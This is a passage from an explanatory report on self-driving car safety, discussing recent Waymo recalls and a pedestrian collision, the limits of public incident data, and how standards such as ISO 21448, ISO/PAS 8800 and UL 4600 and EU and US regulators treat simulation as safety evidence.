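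Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The repeated entries into construction zones fit Koopman's warning about retraining, but an incomplete first repair could also explain them.

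A collision with a pedestrian doesn't necessarily involve a perception error either. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before contact. The authorities were still investigating. If the statement is correct, better segmentation would have helped little, but driving more slowly past the parked SUV might have helped.

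None of these accounts gives the number of miles driven or construction zones passed, so they can't supply a failure rate. The recalls also don't show how often the cars miss pedestrians, because a miss that causes no incident usually leaves no public record.

### What standards and regulators ask of simulated evidence

Under the main standards, developers can use simulation as part of the evidence for safety, but they have to justify relying on it. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken, such as a network missing a person in glare. Developers following it reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Simulation suits the known scenarios better, since someone has to describe a scene or a range of scenes before a computer can render it.

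ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with machine learning in road vehicles and calls for a safety argument that covers the data as well as the trained model. If the test data are synthetic, the developer has to explain why they represent real conditions well enough for the claim. The paired comparison of real and rendered images is one way to support that explanation.

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument that links each claim about the vehicle to evidence. The standard doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. A developer could therefore cite a million simulated encounters as evidence, but would also have to defend the simulator and the choice of scenes.

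The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles allow virtual tests if the manufacturer demonstrates that its simulation tools are credible, including by comparison with physical tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts largely through investigations and recalls. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended a mandatory safety self-assessment for companies testing automated driving systems on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) responded in a letter of 6 March. This self-assessment would describe a company's own safety measures, a much weaker check than an independent test of how often its network misses people.
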